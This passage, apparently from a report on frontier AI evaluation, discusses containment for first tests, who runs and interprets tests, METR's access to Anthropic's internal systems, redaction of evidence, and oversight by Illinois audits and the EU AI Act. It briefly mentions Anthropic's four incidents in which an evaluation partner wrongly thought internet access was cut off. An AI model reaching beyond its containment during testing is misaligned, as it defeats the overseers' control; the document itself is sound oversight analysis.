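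Earlier tests can't remove the problem completely, because the first test has to be run on a model whose abilities nobody knows. That test needs the strongest containment. The evaluation partner in Anthropic's four incidents thought it had cut off internet access, and Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents.

### Who runs the tests

Developers choose most of their own tests, run them and interpret the results, and they lose money if those results lead them to delay a product. OpenAI's Critical rating went against that interest, which gives readers a reassurance they lack when a result is favourable and they see only the company's account of it.

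Government institutes and independent organisations can run separate tests, as AISI and Irregular did, but they depend on developers for access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Reviews can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, and in the second it anticipated changes to the report's public text.

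Access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, with no Anthropic veto over what they publish. The company kept a right to redact confidential information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That may be true, and METR listed what was missing as far as it could, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, much as they do with a secret answer key.

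The Illinois audits should help from 2028, though an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework is more likely to notice a skipped test than a weak one. The EU's AI Act gives more power to a public authority, the European Commission, which can evaluate the most powerful models itself and, if necessary, restrict or recall them, although it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.
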